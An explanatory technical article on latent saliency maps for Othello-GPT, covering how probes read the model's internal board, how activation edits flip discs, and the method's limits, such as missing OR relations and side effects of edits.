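# Latent saliency maps in Othello-GPT

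## How Othello-GPT represents the board and how that board can be edited

A latent saliency map is a picture of a game board in which the colour of each tile shows how much the disc on it contributes to a move that a neural network predicts. Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced the technique in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) for Othello-GPT, a small language model that they trained on written records of the board game Othello. The network's input is only a list of moves, but they found that its internal activity encodes the board, which is why the maps are called "latent". They made the maps by changing one disc at a time in this encoded board and recording how the probability of the predicted move changed.

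A latent saliency map can be no more reliable than the evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the board and that editing this encoding changes the model's predictions as a real change on the board would.

### The game and the model

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Two discs of each colour start in the centre. A legal move must trap a straight line of one or more opposing discs, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* calls this outflanking. The player then flips every trapped disc to their own colour. A player who cannot outflank any discs forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

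Suppose it is Black's turn and four neighbouring tiles in a row are empty, white, white and black. Black may play on the empty tile because the two white discs would then lie between two black ones. If the disc at the far end were white, this line would not make the move legal, and Black could play there only if another line allowed it. Legality therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which keep changing. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) reports an average of 2.2 flipped discs per move in random games. A list of moves records where each disc was placed and, as long as nobody forfeits a turn, who placed it, but finding a disc's current colour requires replaying the flips.

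Othello-GPT predicts the next move in a game of Othello from the list of moves so far. It is a transformer, the design behind GPT language models, with 8 layers, 8 attention heads in each layer and a vocabulary of 60 tokens. Each token stands for one tile on which a player can place a disc. The four centre tiles have no tokens because they are filled before play starts. The model first turns each move in the list into a vector of 512 numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every position, using attention to bring in information from earlier positions. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called an activation. After the eighth layer, a linear classifier converts the activation at the last position into a probability for each of the 60 possible next moves.

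Li and colleagues did not give the model the rules of Othello or the geometry of the board. It had to learn from the games even that C4 and B4 are neighbouring tiles. The researchers trained two versions of the model. The synthetic model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. The championship model learned from about 112,000 games between expert human players, which is 80% of the 140,526 games that the researchers collected from two online archives. Both datasets carry information about which moves are legal, but only the expert games, which are roughly 180 times fewer, carry information about which moves are good.

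On games held back from training, the synthetic model's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later reran the released synthetic model on 1,000 new random games and found that its predictions were legal in 99.94% of positions. The rate fell to 98.67% just after a forfeited turn, which the move list does not mark.

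To test whether the model had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, excluding all those that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which make up a quarter of all possible games. The new model's illegal-move rate was still only 0.02%. The researchers acknowledged that some boards in the test games can also arise from other openings, but the model takes moves as input, and those sequences of moves were not in its training data.

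### Reading the board with probes

Legal predictions alone do not settle how the network arrives at them. Li and colleagues looked for the board with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes one activation as input and gives a probability for each of the three states a tile can be in: empty, black or white. A simple program replays the moves to supply the right answers, and the probe learns from these while the network's own weights stay fixed. If so small a classifier does well on activations that it has not met before, the activation must hold the state of the tile in a form that is fairly easy to extract. The researchers used 64 separate probes, one per tile, as the first author, Kenneth Li, explained in 2023 in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*

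Linear probes, which compute only weighted sums of the activation's 512 numbers, did poorly. Their lowest error rate was 20.4% on the synthetic model and 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions of the activation, did much better. Their error rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Layer | Synthetic model | Championship model | Random weights |
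|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 11.4 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 12.4 | 26.4 |

The probe on the synthetic model is most accurate at layer 7, where it gets about one of the board's 64 tiles wrong. On the championship model, the probe is most accurate at layer 4, where it gets six tiles wrong on average.

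Probes of a network with random weights can reach 74% accuracy, whereas guessing "empty" every time would be right for only 53% of tiles. Li and colleagues attribute this to information about the moves that survives even in a random network, and Garg's measurements make the explanation more precise. Garg trained classifiers on a summary of each game that included who had placed a disc on each tile and how long ago, but not the resulting flips. They reached 80% accuracy. Only accuracy clearly above 80% is therefore evidence that the network has worked out the flips. The linear probes of 2022 do not meet this standard. The nonlinear probes on the synthetic model meet it easily from the first layer on. Those on the championship model also meet it, though the comparison is looser because Garg's figure comes from random games.

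Li and colleagues concluded from the gap between linear and nonlinear probes that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later revised this claim in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, where they read the board linearly by using "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

### Changing one disc

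An accurate probe shows that the network encodes the board, but the network might not use that information to make its predictions. So Li and colleagues changed the encoded board and checked whether the predictions changed to match.

Take their example of an edit that turns the disc on E6 from white to black. Call the current board B and the altered board B′; the two differ in that one tile. The researchers run the model on the moves so far, in the ordinary way, up to a chosen starting layer, L_s. There they take the activation x at the last move position, the one from which the prediction will come, and feed it to the probe. The probe reports that E6 is white. They then compute the probe's loss L against B′, which is large as long as the probe gives a low probability to black on E6. Calculus supplies the gradient of this loss, meaning the direction in the space of 512 numbers in which the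 loss rises fastest, and the edit moves the activation a small step the opposite way:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

α sets the step size. The edit uses the same gradient descent that trains a probe, but changes the activation instead of the probe's weights. One step is rarely enough, so the researchers took several, and they found that the result hardly depended on the step size or the number of steps.

They then replace x with x′ and run the next layer, which produces a new activation at the last position. They edit that activation in the same way before running the following layer. They repeat this up to the eighth layer, and the classifier at the end turns the final activation into probabilities for the next move. They edit only the last position, so the activations at earlier positions keep their original values.

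The edit is repeated in later layers because the network can undo a single edit. In one case, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 to black, beginning at the fifth layer. The probe read C4 as black right after the edit, but after the sixth layer, before any further editing, it read the old colour again. Once they had repeated the edit in the later layers, the new colour held.

Attention may explain this. When the sixth layer computes its activation for the last position, it also draws on earlier positions, which are unedited and still encode the original board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), a later paper by three of the same researchers, says that these unedited positions leak the old board into later layers. It adds that editing a single layer did affect the predictions, but less than the repeated edit did. It also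 considers it likely that someone will find a method that needs only one layer, perhaps by editing all the positions in that layer together.

Brodjian and colleagues have since found that a single linear edit, made only at the last position, works about as well as the repeated gradient edit. They compared the two in newly trained Othello models, applying the linear edit once, after the fourth or fifth layer. On a scale from −1, where the predictions fit the legal moves of the old board, to +1, where they fit those of the new one, the linear edit scored +0.82 and the repeated gradient edit +0.83. The linear edit also leaves earlier positions unchanged, so leakage from them is unlikely to be the whole reason the effect of a single gradient edit fades. Part of the problem is probably the gradient edit itself, and repeating it makes up for this.

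### The test on 2,000 boards

Beyond the C4 example, Li and colleagues tested the edit on 2,000 cases, each consisting of an unfinished game, a tile and a new state for that tile. Legal play can reach the altered board in half of the cases but not in the other half. Kenneth Li's example of an unreachable board in The Gradient has two disconnected blocks of discs, which cannot occur because every new disc has to touch one already there. The unreachable boards were meant to be the harder test. No game in the training data could have contained such a board, so the network cannot have learned which moves tend to follow it. If its predictions are right, they must come from applying something like the rule to the edited board.

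To count errors, the researchers compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the N moves the model rated most probable. Each illegal move among the model's top N counted as an error, and so did each legal move missing from them. Without the edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors on reachable boards and 2.59 on unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

Both lists have N entries, so an illegal move on one always displaces a legal move, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most about 6% of the reachable boards had any error. For the unreachable boards, the limit is about 3%.

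The count depends only on which moves rank highest, not on how much probability each one gets, and this matters for maps computed from probabilities. A model trained on random games should spread its probability evenly over all the legal moves, so Li and colleagues also measured how far the predictions after an edit departed from an even spread, and found a similar trend. The main result also held when Brodjian and colleagues flipped one disc in each of 1,000 positions, 20 moves into the game. Their edits worked on both reachable and unreachable boards.

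How well the gradient edit works depends on the layer where it starts. In their main text, Li and colleagues report that the best starting layer for both sets of boards is L_s = 4, which means editing five layers and gives average errors of 0.12 and 0.06. In an appendix, they say L_s = 5 is best. A difference in layer numbering cannot fully explain this, because the lowest average error for reachable boards in the appendix is 0.19, higher than both averages in the main text. Either way, the best place to start is near the middle of the network.

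Starting much earlier fails because the first layers do not yet represent the board reliably. The probes' error rates in the table are highest there, and an edit that follows an unreliable probe can push the activation in a harmful direction. Starting much later fails because too few layers remain to recompute the legal moves, even though the edit changes the board that the probe reads. Brodjian and colleagues found the same limit in their own models, where the gradient edit worked only if it began before the output of the sixth layer. According to their analysis, the network finishes assembling the board after the fourth or fifth layer and uses the remaining layers to compute legal moves from it, without going back to the earlier positions.

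## How each tile gets its score, and what the score misses

Li and colleagues give a short algorithm for turning these edits into a latent saliency map. It starts from the current board and one legal move. In their published maps, this is the move to which the model assigns the highest probability.

1. Run the model on the moves so far and record p₀, the probability of the chosen move.
2. Pick one disc, on tile s, and edit the activations so that the probe reads the opposite colour there.
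3. Let the model finish its prediction and record p_s, the new probability of the same move.
4. Give the tile the score S = p₀ − p_s.
5. Return to the unedited activations and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next disc.

A positive score means the move became less likely when the disc changed colour, so the disc's present colour supports the move. A negative score means the change made the move more likely.

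Before colouring the map, the researchers subtract the board's mean score from every tile. High values are red and low values are blue. Suppose a board has 20 discs, two scoring 0.125 and the rest 0, and the mean covers only the discs. The mean is then 0.0125, so the map shows 0.1125 for the two discs and −0.0125 for the other 18. Subtracting the mean doesn't change how the discs rank, but a pale blue disc may have had no effect on the move.

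In The Gradient, Kenneth Li works through an example that measures how much the white disc on D4 contributes to the model's prediction of D6. He runs the model normally and records the probability of D6, then does the same while editing D4 from white to black. The difference between the two probabilities is D4's score. In the finished map, the tile that contributes most to D6 is D5, which lies between the two. This makes sense under the rules of Othello, because flipping the disc next to the move always breaks the line through it, while flipping a disc further along may leave a shorter or longer line that still works.

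The procedure skips empty tiles because a disc has one opposite colour, but an empty tile could become either black or white. Skipping them loses little information about legality. The chosen tile must be empty, but filling any other empty tile cannot make a legal move illegal, because the line that makes it legal consists only of discs. However, a model that has learned strategy may depend on empty tiles in ways that the map leaves out. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) lists the same limitation for its saliency maps of chess and Go programs. Those maps are made by removing pieces, so they cannot show the importance of an empty square or file, which can matter a great deal to a chess move.

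### Comparison with input saliency and TCAV

Most saliency maps score a network's input. For an image classifier, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) takes the derivative of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to each pixel. The class score is most sensitive to small changes in the pixels with the largest derivatives.

The same method, applied to Othello-GPT, would score the moves in the list. It might show that the seventh move matters to the prediction, but one move can flip several discs, so a player would still not know which disc to look at. Li and colleagues' map scores the discs directly.

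Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, had already moved from inputs to concepts that people understand. Their method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It can measure, for instance, how much a classifier's prediction of "zebra" depends on stripes. The user collects striped pictures and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v points at right angles to the boundary between the sets, towards the striped side. For a picture x with activation f(x), the sensitivity of the zebra score h to stripes is

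S = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV measures how fast the zebra score changes as the activation begins to move in the direction of more stripes. The final score is the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive.

Li and colleagues regard latent saliency maps as a generalisation of TCAV, with "white disc on D4" as the concept instead of "stripes" and the probe as the concept classifier. TCAV measures the effect of an infinitely small step in the activation, while the edit changes the activation until the probe classifies the tile differently. The generalisation covers only this measure of sensitivity. TCAV then summarises a whole class of inputs in one number, whereas a latent saliency map describes one move in one position.

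The researchers also tried the small-step version on Othello-GPT as a baseline. For linear probes, each tile's concept vector was its normalised probe weights. For nonlinear probes, it was the direction that would most strengthen the probe's current reading at the given activation. A tile's score was the dot product of its concept vector with the gradient of the move's probability. The two sets of heatmaps resembled each other, but neither matched the rules of Othello well.

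The choice of vector made little difference, so Li and colleagues suspect that the problem is treating the prediction as linear. That is plausible, because a move is either legal or illegal. Shifting the representation of a white disc slightly towards black should not affect whether a move is legal, and a derivative measures only the effect of such small shifts.

### The synthetic model's maps

With full edits, the match is much better. On the synthetic model, the high scores fall on the tiles that make the predicted move legal, and in almost all cases the other tiles score lower. The championship model's maps are more complex. Li and colleagues think an experienced Othello player could guess from the synthetic model's maps what it had learned to do. Kenneth Li adds that someone who did not know the game could perhaps work out the rule.

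The Gradient shows eight such maps as illustrations, not as a measurement over many positions. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu made a similar map in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), using logits, the model's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. They call it only a qualitative demonstration.

The rules of Othello allow a stricter check because they determine the correct scores for an ideal model, one that always represents the board correctly and divides its probability equally among the legal moves. The figures in the examples below come from that calculation, not from Li and colleagues.

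### Several discs on one line

Suppose Black has 8 legal moves, including A1, so each has a probability of 0.125. B1 and C1 are white, D1 is black, E1 is empty, and no other line from A1 matters. Suppose also that no flip changes the number of other legal moves.

| Disc flipped | B1 | C1 | D1 | Is A1 legal? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | white | white | black | yes | – |
| B1 | black | white | black | no | 0.125 |
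| C1 | white | black | black | yes | 0 |
| D1 | white | white | white | no | 0.125 |

C1 scores 0 even though a move to A1 would capture it. If C1 is changed to black, A1 is still a legal move because Black traps B1 between A1 and C1. Li and colleagues saw in their own maps that when a move captures several discs in a line, only the first one registers. They say this differs slightly from human intuition but is expected from the algorithm. The Gradient describes the maps as picking out the disc at the far end and all the captured discs in between, which overstates what they show when a line has more than one captured disc.

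The disc at the far end of the line can also score 0. If E1 held a black disc, flipping D1 to white would extend the line to three white discs followed by the black disc at E1, so the move would stay legal and D1 would score 0. When a single line makes the move legal, only the disc next to the move is certain to get a nonzero score.

Erasing discs instead of flipping their colours would recover C1. Nanda and colleagues also made edits of this kind, which make the model represent a disc's tile as empty. With their linear method, the predictions averaged 0.02 errors after erasing and 0.10 after flipping. Emptying B1, C1 or D1 breaks the line, so a map made by erasing would give each of the three tiles a score of 0.125. Erasing would have its own side effect, because the emptied tile can become a legal move.

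### Several lines for one move

Now suppose that two short lines lead from A1. Along the row, B1 is white, C1 is black and D1 is empty. Down the column, A2 is white, A3 is black and A4 is empty. Either line is enough to make A1 legal:

A1 is legal if (B1 is white AND C1 is black) OR (A2 is white AND A3 is black)

Flipping any one of these four discs breaks one line but leaves the other intact, so A1 stays legal. With the number of legal moves again held fixed, its probability stays at 0.125, and all four discs score 0. Flipping B1 and A2 together, however, makes A1 illegal and lowers its probability from 0.125 to 0. On the map, the four discs that make the move legal would look the same as discs unrelated to it.

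Li and colleagues explain that their method can show the AND within a line, because every part of it is needed, but not the OR across lines. They leave open how to extract the whole rule, even with an unlimited number of edits.

The same difficulty arises in activation patching, a technique for studying networks by copying activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish noising from denoising. In noising, researchers corrupt one part of a normal run to find out which parts the behaviour needs. In denoising, they restore one part of a corrupted run to find out which parts are enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising finds both A and B if an output needs both, but it finds neither if either one is enough, because corrupting one then changes nothing. A latent saliency map is a kind of noising in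 which discs take the place of network parts.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a real example of such an OR. Some attention heads in language models have little effect until another head fails, and then take over its function. These backups usually make up for only part of the loss, about 70% in a study Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so the original head still shows some effect. In Othello the second line replaces the first completely, so the ideal scores are exactly 0.

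Denoising one disc at a time would not solve the problem. If all four discs start in the wrong colour, A1 is illegal, and restoring any one of them leaves it illegal because each line needs both of its discs. A1 becomes legal only when both B1 and C1, or both A2 and A3, are back in their original colours.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove more generally that noising recovers every input to an AND gate but not every input to an OR gate, and that denoising does the reverse. They therefore combine the two, as *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also proposes. Their analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, because gates in between make the effects hard to separate. Othello's rule does not meet that assumption, since the AND for each line feeds an OR across the lines.

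Flipping discs jointly does reveal all four, and the Shapley value, a concept from game theory, can turn the results into one score per disc. If we flip the four discs one at a time, a disc's Shapley value is the fall in A1's probability when that disc is flipped, averaged over all possible orders. In every order, the whole fall of 0.125 comes at the flip that breaks the last unbroken line. Each disc is equally likely to cause it, so each receives 0.125/4, or 0.03125.

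Shapley values do not fix the single-line example, where B1 receives about 0.104, D1 about 0.042 and C1 about −0.021. C1's value is negative because turning it black makes A1 legal again if D1 has already turned white. Averaging over more flips of the same kind does not remove this problem, because it comes from replacing white with black.

Exact Shapley values require many edits. Flipping each disc on its own takes 20 edits for a board with 20 discs, but exact Shapley values require testing every possible set of flips, and there are 2²⁰ of these, more than a million. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) counts the same 2^N possibilities for masks over an image. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which applies the method to the parts of image classifiers, describes it as well suited to separating interactions but lists the large amount of computation it needs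 as a drawback.

Testing only pairs of tiles would take 190 edits on the same board. Pairs are enough when two lines support a move, but a move can capture discs along as many as eight lines. Someone who knew the rules could save work by flipping only the discs next to the move, but the map would then depend on the rule it was meant to reveal. Joint flips also change several tiles at once, and the test on 2,000 boards covered only single-tile edits.

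### Changes in the number of legal moves

So far the examples have held the number of legal moves fixed, but flipping a disc often makes moves elsewhere on the board legal or illegal. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, these changes alter the probability of A1 even when the flip doesn't affect whether A1 is legal.

Suppose that flipping a disc leaves A1 legal but raises the number of legal moves from 8 to 10. The ideal model's probability for A1 falls from 0.125 to 0.1, so the disc scores 0.125 − 0.1 = 0.025. If the flip instead lowers the number of legal moves to 5, the probability rises to 0.2 and the disc scores −0.075. In both cases the disc gets a nonzero score even though it doesn't affect whether Black may play A1.

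A flip that leaves the move legal but changes the number of legal moves from N to M scores 1/N − 1/M. This is always less than 1/N, the score of an indispensable disc, whose flip makes the move illegal. Indispensable discs therefore always rank above the false positives, which fits the clear pattern in the synthetic model's maps. Negative scores have no similar limit. A flip that cuts the legal moves from 8 to 4 scores −0.125, equal in magnitude to the score of an indispensable disc.

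The ranking fails when two lines each make the move legal. The four discs that make A1 legal then score 0, while an unrelated disc whose flip opens two moves elsewhere scores 0.025, which would make it the reddest tile on the map.

The colours are also hard to compare between positions, because a disc that is essential to a move's legality scores 0.25 when there are 4 legal moves but 0.0625 when there are 16.

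Puri and colleagues dealt with such side effects in chess and Go. Their score starts with the same difference as Li and colleagues', but they compute the normalised values from the moves' expected rewards. They add a term that lowers a piece's score if removing it changes the balance among the other moves, and they compare only moves that are legal both before and after the removal.

To test the method, three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. The combined score matched their choices better than the difference alone. In a separate study, 40 players solved 56.67% of puzzles without a map and 72.41% with the new maps. With maps from two older methods, they solved 40.84% and 24.60%, so a map that highlights the wrong pieces can be worse than no map.

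Comparing only moves that are legal on both boards would remove the false scores in the examples above. When the number of legal moves rises from 8 to 10 and the original 8 stay legal, A1's share among those 8 is 1/8 before and after the flip. When the number falls to 5, all of them original moves, A1's share among those 5 is 1/5 both times. Applied literally, though, this restriction would leave the most important discs without a score. In the single-line example, flipping B1 makes A1 illegal, so A1 would drop out of the comparison. A version for Othello would have to keep the chosen move in the comparison even when the flip makes it illegal.

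## Whether an edit changes only the intended tile, and whether the model uses it

A latent saliency map relies on each edit having the same effect as flipping one disc on a real board. The edit must be complete, leaving no trace of the old colour that still affects the prediction, and selective, leaving the other tiles unchanged. The model must also compute its moves from the board state that the probe reads.

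An incomplete edit can give a disc a score close to 0 even though the move depends on that disc. An edit that also changes other tiles can give a disc a score that is really due to another disc. If the model doesn't use the represented board at all, the scores reflect only the edit's other effects on the model.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

The first two terms come from *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024), which measured both with a second set of probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the edit. The separate probes matter because gradient descent will usually produce the intended output from the probe it runs on, even if the edit doesn't change the information the rest of the network uses.

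For a single edit, the two measures are

completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

Both formulas use the second probe's probabilities, the first for the edited property and the other for a property that should stay the same. The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest possible distance from the starting probabilities.

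Suppose an edit is meant to turn D4 black, and afterwards the second probe gives D4 a probability of 0.9 for black and 0.1 for white. Completeness is 0.9. If the same edit lowers the probability that E4 is white from 0.95 to 0.75 and raises the probability that it is black from 0.05 to 0.25, selectivity for E4 is 0.8.

Canby and colleagues tested six kinds of edit on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The edits were meant to change whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but not the grammatical number of another noun just before the missing verb. These are the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that maximized its reliability (the harmonic mean of the two measures).

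| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient, new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | gradient, new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | gradient, new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | linear, new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

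Every method traded one quality against the other, because past a certain strength, a stronger edit disturbed the second noun more. The gradient methods most resemble Li and colleagues' edit, since they also change an activation to satisfy a nonlinear probe. They were the least selective, but only in the late layers. In layers 1 to 9 of BERT's 12, they were more reliable than the linear method. The Othello edit starts near the middle of the network and continues to the end, so it covers both regions.

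INLP and RLACE try to delete all information about a property, whereas erasing a disc in Othello changes the tile to another normal state, "empty". The poor results for removal are therefore not evidence against erasing a disc.

### Side effects on other tiles

A single activation of 512 numbers encodes all 64 tiles, so Li and colleagues expected that an edit might flip tiles they had not meant to change. They tried adding a penalty to the loss:

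L = L(edited tile, new state) + β · Σ L(other tile, current state)

With β = 0, gradient descent optimizes only the probe's prediction for the edited tile. A larger β penalizes changes to the probe's predictions for the other tiles more heavily. For edits starting at L_s = 5 on the reachable boards, the average number of wrong moves was as follows.

| β | Errors |
|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.22 |
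| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 |

The researchers concluded that the penalty did not clearly help. Only one of the nine penalised settings beat the unpenalised edit, and only slightly, while the setting next to it was the worst of all. One possible reason is that keeping the other tiles unchanged may also limit the intended change, a trade-off that Canby and colleagues found.

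These numbers count wrong moves rather than flipped tiles, so they measure selectivity only indirectly. If an edit also flips a disc that doesn't affect which moves are legal, the error count stays at 0. The low error counts in the test on 2,000 boards show that edits rarely have side effects that change the legal moves. But a map needs one edit per disc, so if up to 6% of edits go wrong, a map of 20 discs could contain about one faulty edit. Many of these faults would affect moves other than the one being mapped.

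In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin retrained the model on 5 million random games and edited its represented board by adding a vector to the activation after a single layer. In one position, he flipped A1 from white to black, which should not have changed the legal moves. The edit also flipped B2 to black in the represented board, and the model then wrongly gave B4 a low probability.

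On a latent saliency map for B4, A1 would get a high score. If there were 10 legal moves and B4's probability fell from 0.1 to nearly 0, A1 would score almost 0.1, as much as a disc that B4 needs to be legal. Yet A1 isn't on any row, column or diagonal through B4, so it cannot help make B4 legal, and the score should go to B2 instead. Spotting this mistake requires already knowing the rules, so someone using the map to discover them would miss it.

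Baldwin suggests two possible causes. The model may store A1 and B2 in overlapping directions, or the probe may have learned a correlation from the games and be using B2 as a weak clue to A1. A better probe could fix the second problem, but the first would be harder to avoid.

Later work gives the first explanation some support. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that builds each reading from one vector for the tile and another for its state, instead of learning 192 unrelated directions (64 tiles times 3 states). It reached 99% accuracy with 52-dimensional tile vectors. Sixty-four vectors in 52 dimensions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so the board can be read accurately even when the tiles' vectors overlap. This makes the overlap between A1 and B2 less surprising, though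 it doesn't prove that the overlap comes from the model.

Lee and colleagues also edited several tiles at once and reported near-zero errors, which is encouraging for maps based on joint flips. However, they tried every combination of strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 for each test case, so their result shows that a suitable strength usually exists. Someone mapping an unfamiliar model has no list of correct moves to tune against and must choose the strength in advance.

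### Linear edits and abnormal activations

Gradient descent may also produce an activation unlike any that the model computes in a real game, because it can adjust all 512 numbers in any way that satisfies the probe. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, said he distrusted such a powerful method for this reason. He still found Li and colleagues' evidence very strong, because the model had computed the correct legal moves for the edited boards, which is not trivial.

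Nanda's work then made the powerful method unnecessary. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so the direction for black reverses every turn, and no fixed weighted sum can track it. Linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75% for probes trained on black and white.

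To flip a disc, they simply add the probe's direction for the new state to the activation at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the direction, such as the one for "D4 is mine", and α is the strength. On 1,000 test cases, this edit averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient edit and 2.72 with no edit. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, used the same kind of edit successfully on newly trained models, including some trained on Othello variants with different rules. They caution that editing all eight layers may be a stronger intervention than necessary.

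Because the two methods agree, the original result is unlikely to be a quirk of gradient descent. But the two edits may not give the same probabilities, which are what a map records. Baldwin notes that in Nanda's first examples, the newly legal moves received much lower probabilities than the original legal moves. A count of the top-ranked moves can miss such a difference.

A linear edit that changes only a disc's colour may also leave in place a separate signal for whether the latest move flipped that disc. Nanda and colleagues found this signal and subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc. The average number of errors, measured against the board with that disc's colour changed, fell from 1.686 to 0.486, so the signal affects the model's predictions.

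Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common edits push activations outside their natural range, even when the edits move them along a single average direction. To see how an edit can do this, suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both normal, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is √2 · r from the origin.

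Any edit to Othello-GPT's activations makes them differ somewhat from those a legal game would produce. If the edit makes the model represent an unreachable board, no legal game would produce the edited activation. Even when the new board is reachable, the unedited activations at earlier positions in the move sequence still encode the old game.

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it lies in directions that have no effect on the later layers, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a computation that normal inputs never trigger. Such a pathway might produce the expected answer, in which case a successful edit would not be evidence of how the model normally works.

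To test whether researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. Measuring how far an edited activation lay from its normal neighbours did not help. This measure never scored above 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, and on one task it scored between 0.21 and 0.46. An edit that stays close to normal activations can therefore still work through the wrong pathway.

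The problem seems rare in ordinary models, though not absent. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on individual units working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits of one kind did so on one task. The check can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range but their combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen did not test Othello-GPT, but two differences make it less likely that an edit there works through a hidden pathway. First, the edits that most often used the planted pathways had been trained to produce the desired answer, whereas Li and colleagues' gradient descent optimizes the probe's reading of the board, not the moves. Second, Liu and Chen's edits only had to switch the model between two answers, but an Othello edit has to produce a whole set of legal moves. A hidden pathway is much less likely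 to get all of them right on hundreds of boards.

### Whether the moves follow from the board

In Brodjian and colleagues' account, the model first assembles the board and then works out the legal moves from it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes this as the usual account. Baldwin's most drastic edit supports it. He replaced the entire activation after one layer with one calculated from the board of a different game. This destroys any information that the board probe does not capture, yet the model still separated the legal moves on the new board from the illegal ones. In about 28,000 tests, the replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5.

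Like the gradient edit, linear edits fail if they are made in too late a layer. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that edits in the last two layers had no effect on the model's moves, although linear probes there were 99.5% accurate. Their edits also worked less well late in the game. In a one-layer model that played legal moves about 95% of the time, they could read much of the board, but editing it did not steer the model's predictions.

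Their own saliency map uses edits at layer 6. It shows the change in a move's logit after each flip, so a disc that supports the move has a negative value, the reverse of Li and colleagues' sign convention. Logits have an advantage over probabilities here because they don't have to add up to 1, so a flip that opens legal moves elsewhere need not change the logit of the move being explained.

Nanda and colleagues found another complication in the second half of the game. For each position, they compared the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 tiles correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's top-ranked moves were all legal. They read the moves at each layer by applying the model's final classifier to that layer's activations. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the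 game.

The pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the tiles to be correct, or only the tiles that made each move legal. This counts against the explanation that the model doesn't need the whole board to find the legal moves. The researchers suggest that the model has shortcuts for the endgame, when few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves. For instance, it might check whether an empty tile is on the border or surrounded by the current player's discs.

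Editing the board still worked. In 1,000 positions after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112, a reduction of about 94%, compared with 96% in the main test. The model may first predict moves with a shortcut and then use the board to correct them in later layers. Hazineh and colleagues' weaker late-game results don't necessarily conflict with this, since they edited only one layer and Nanda and colleagues edited all of them. A shortcut could still make a disc's score on the map too low by keeping some probability on a move that the edit has made illegal.

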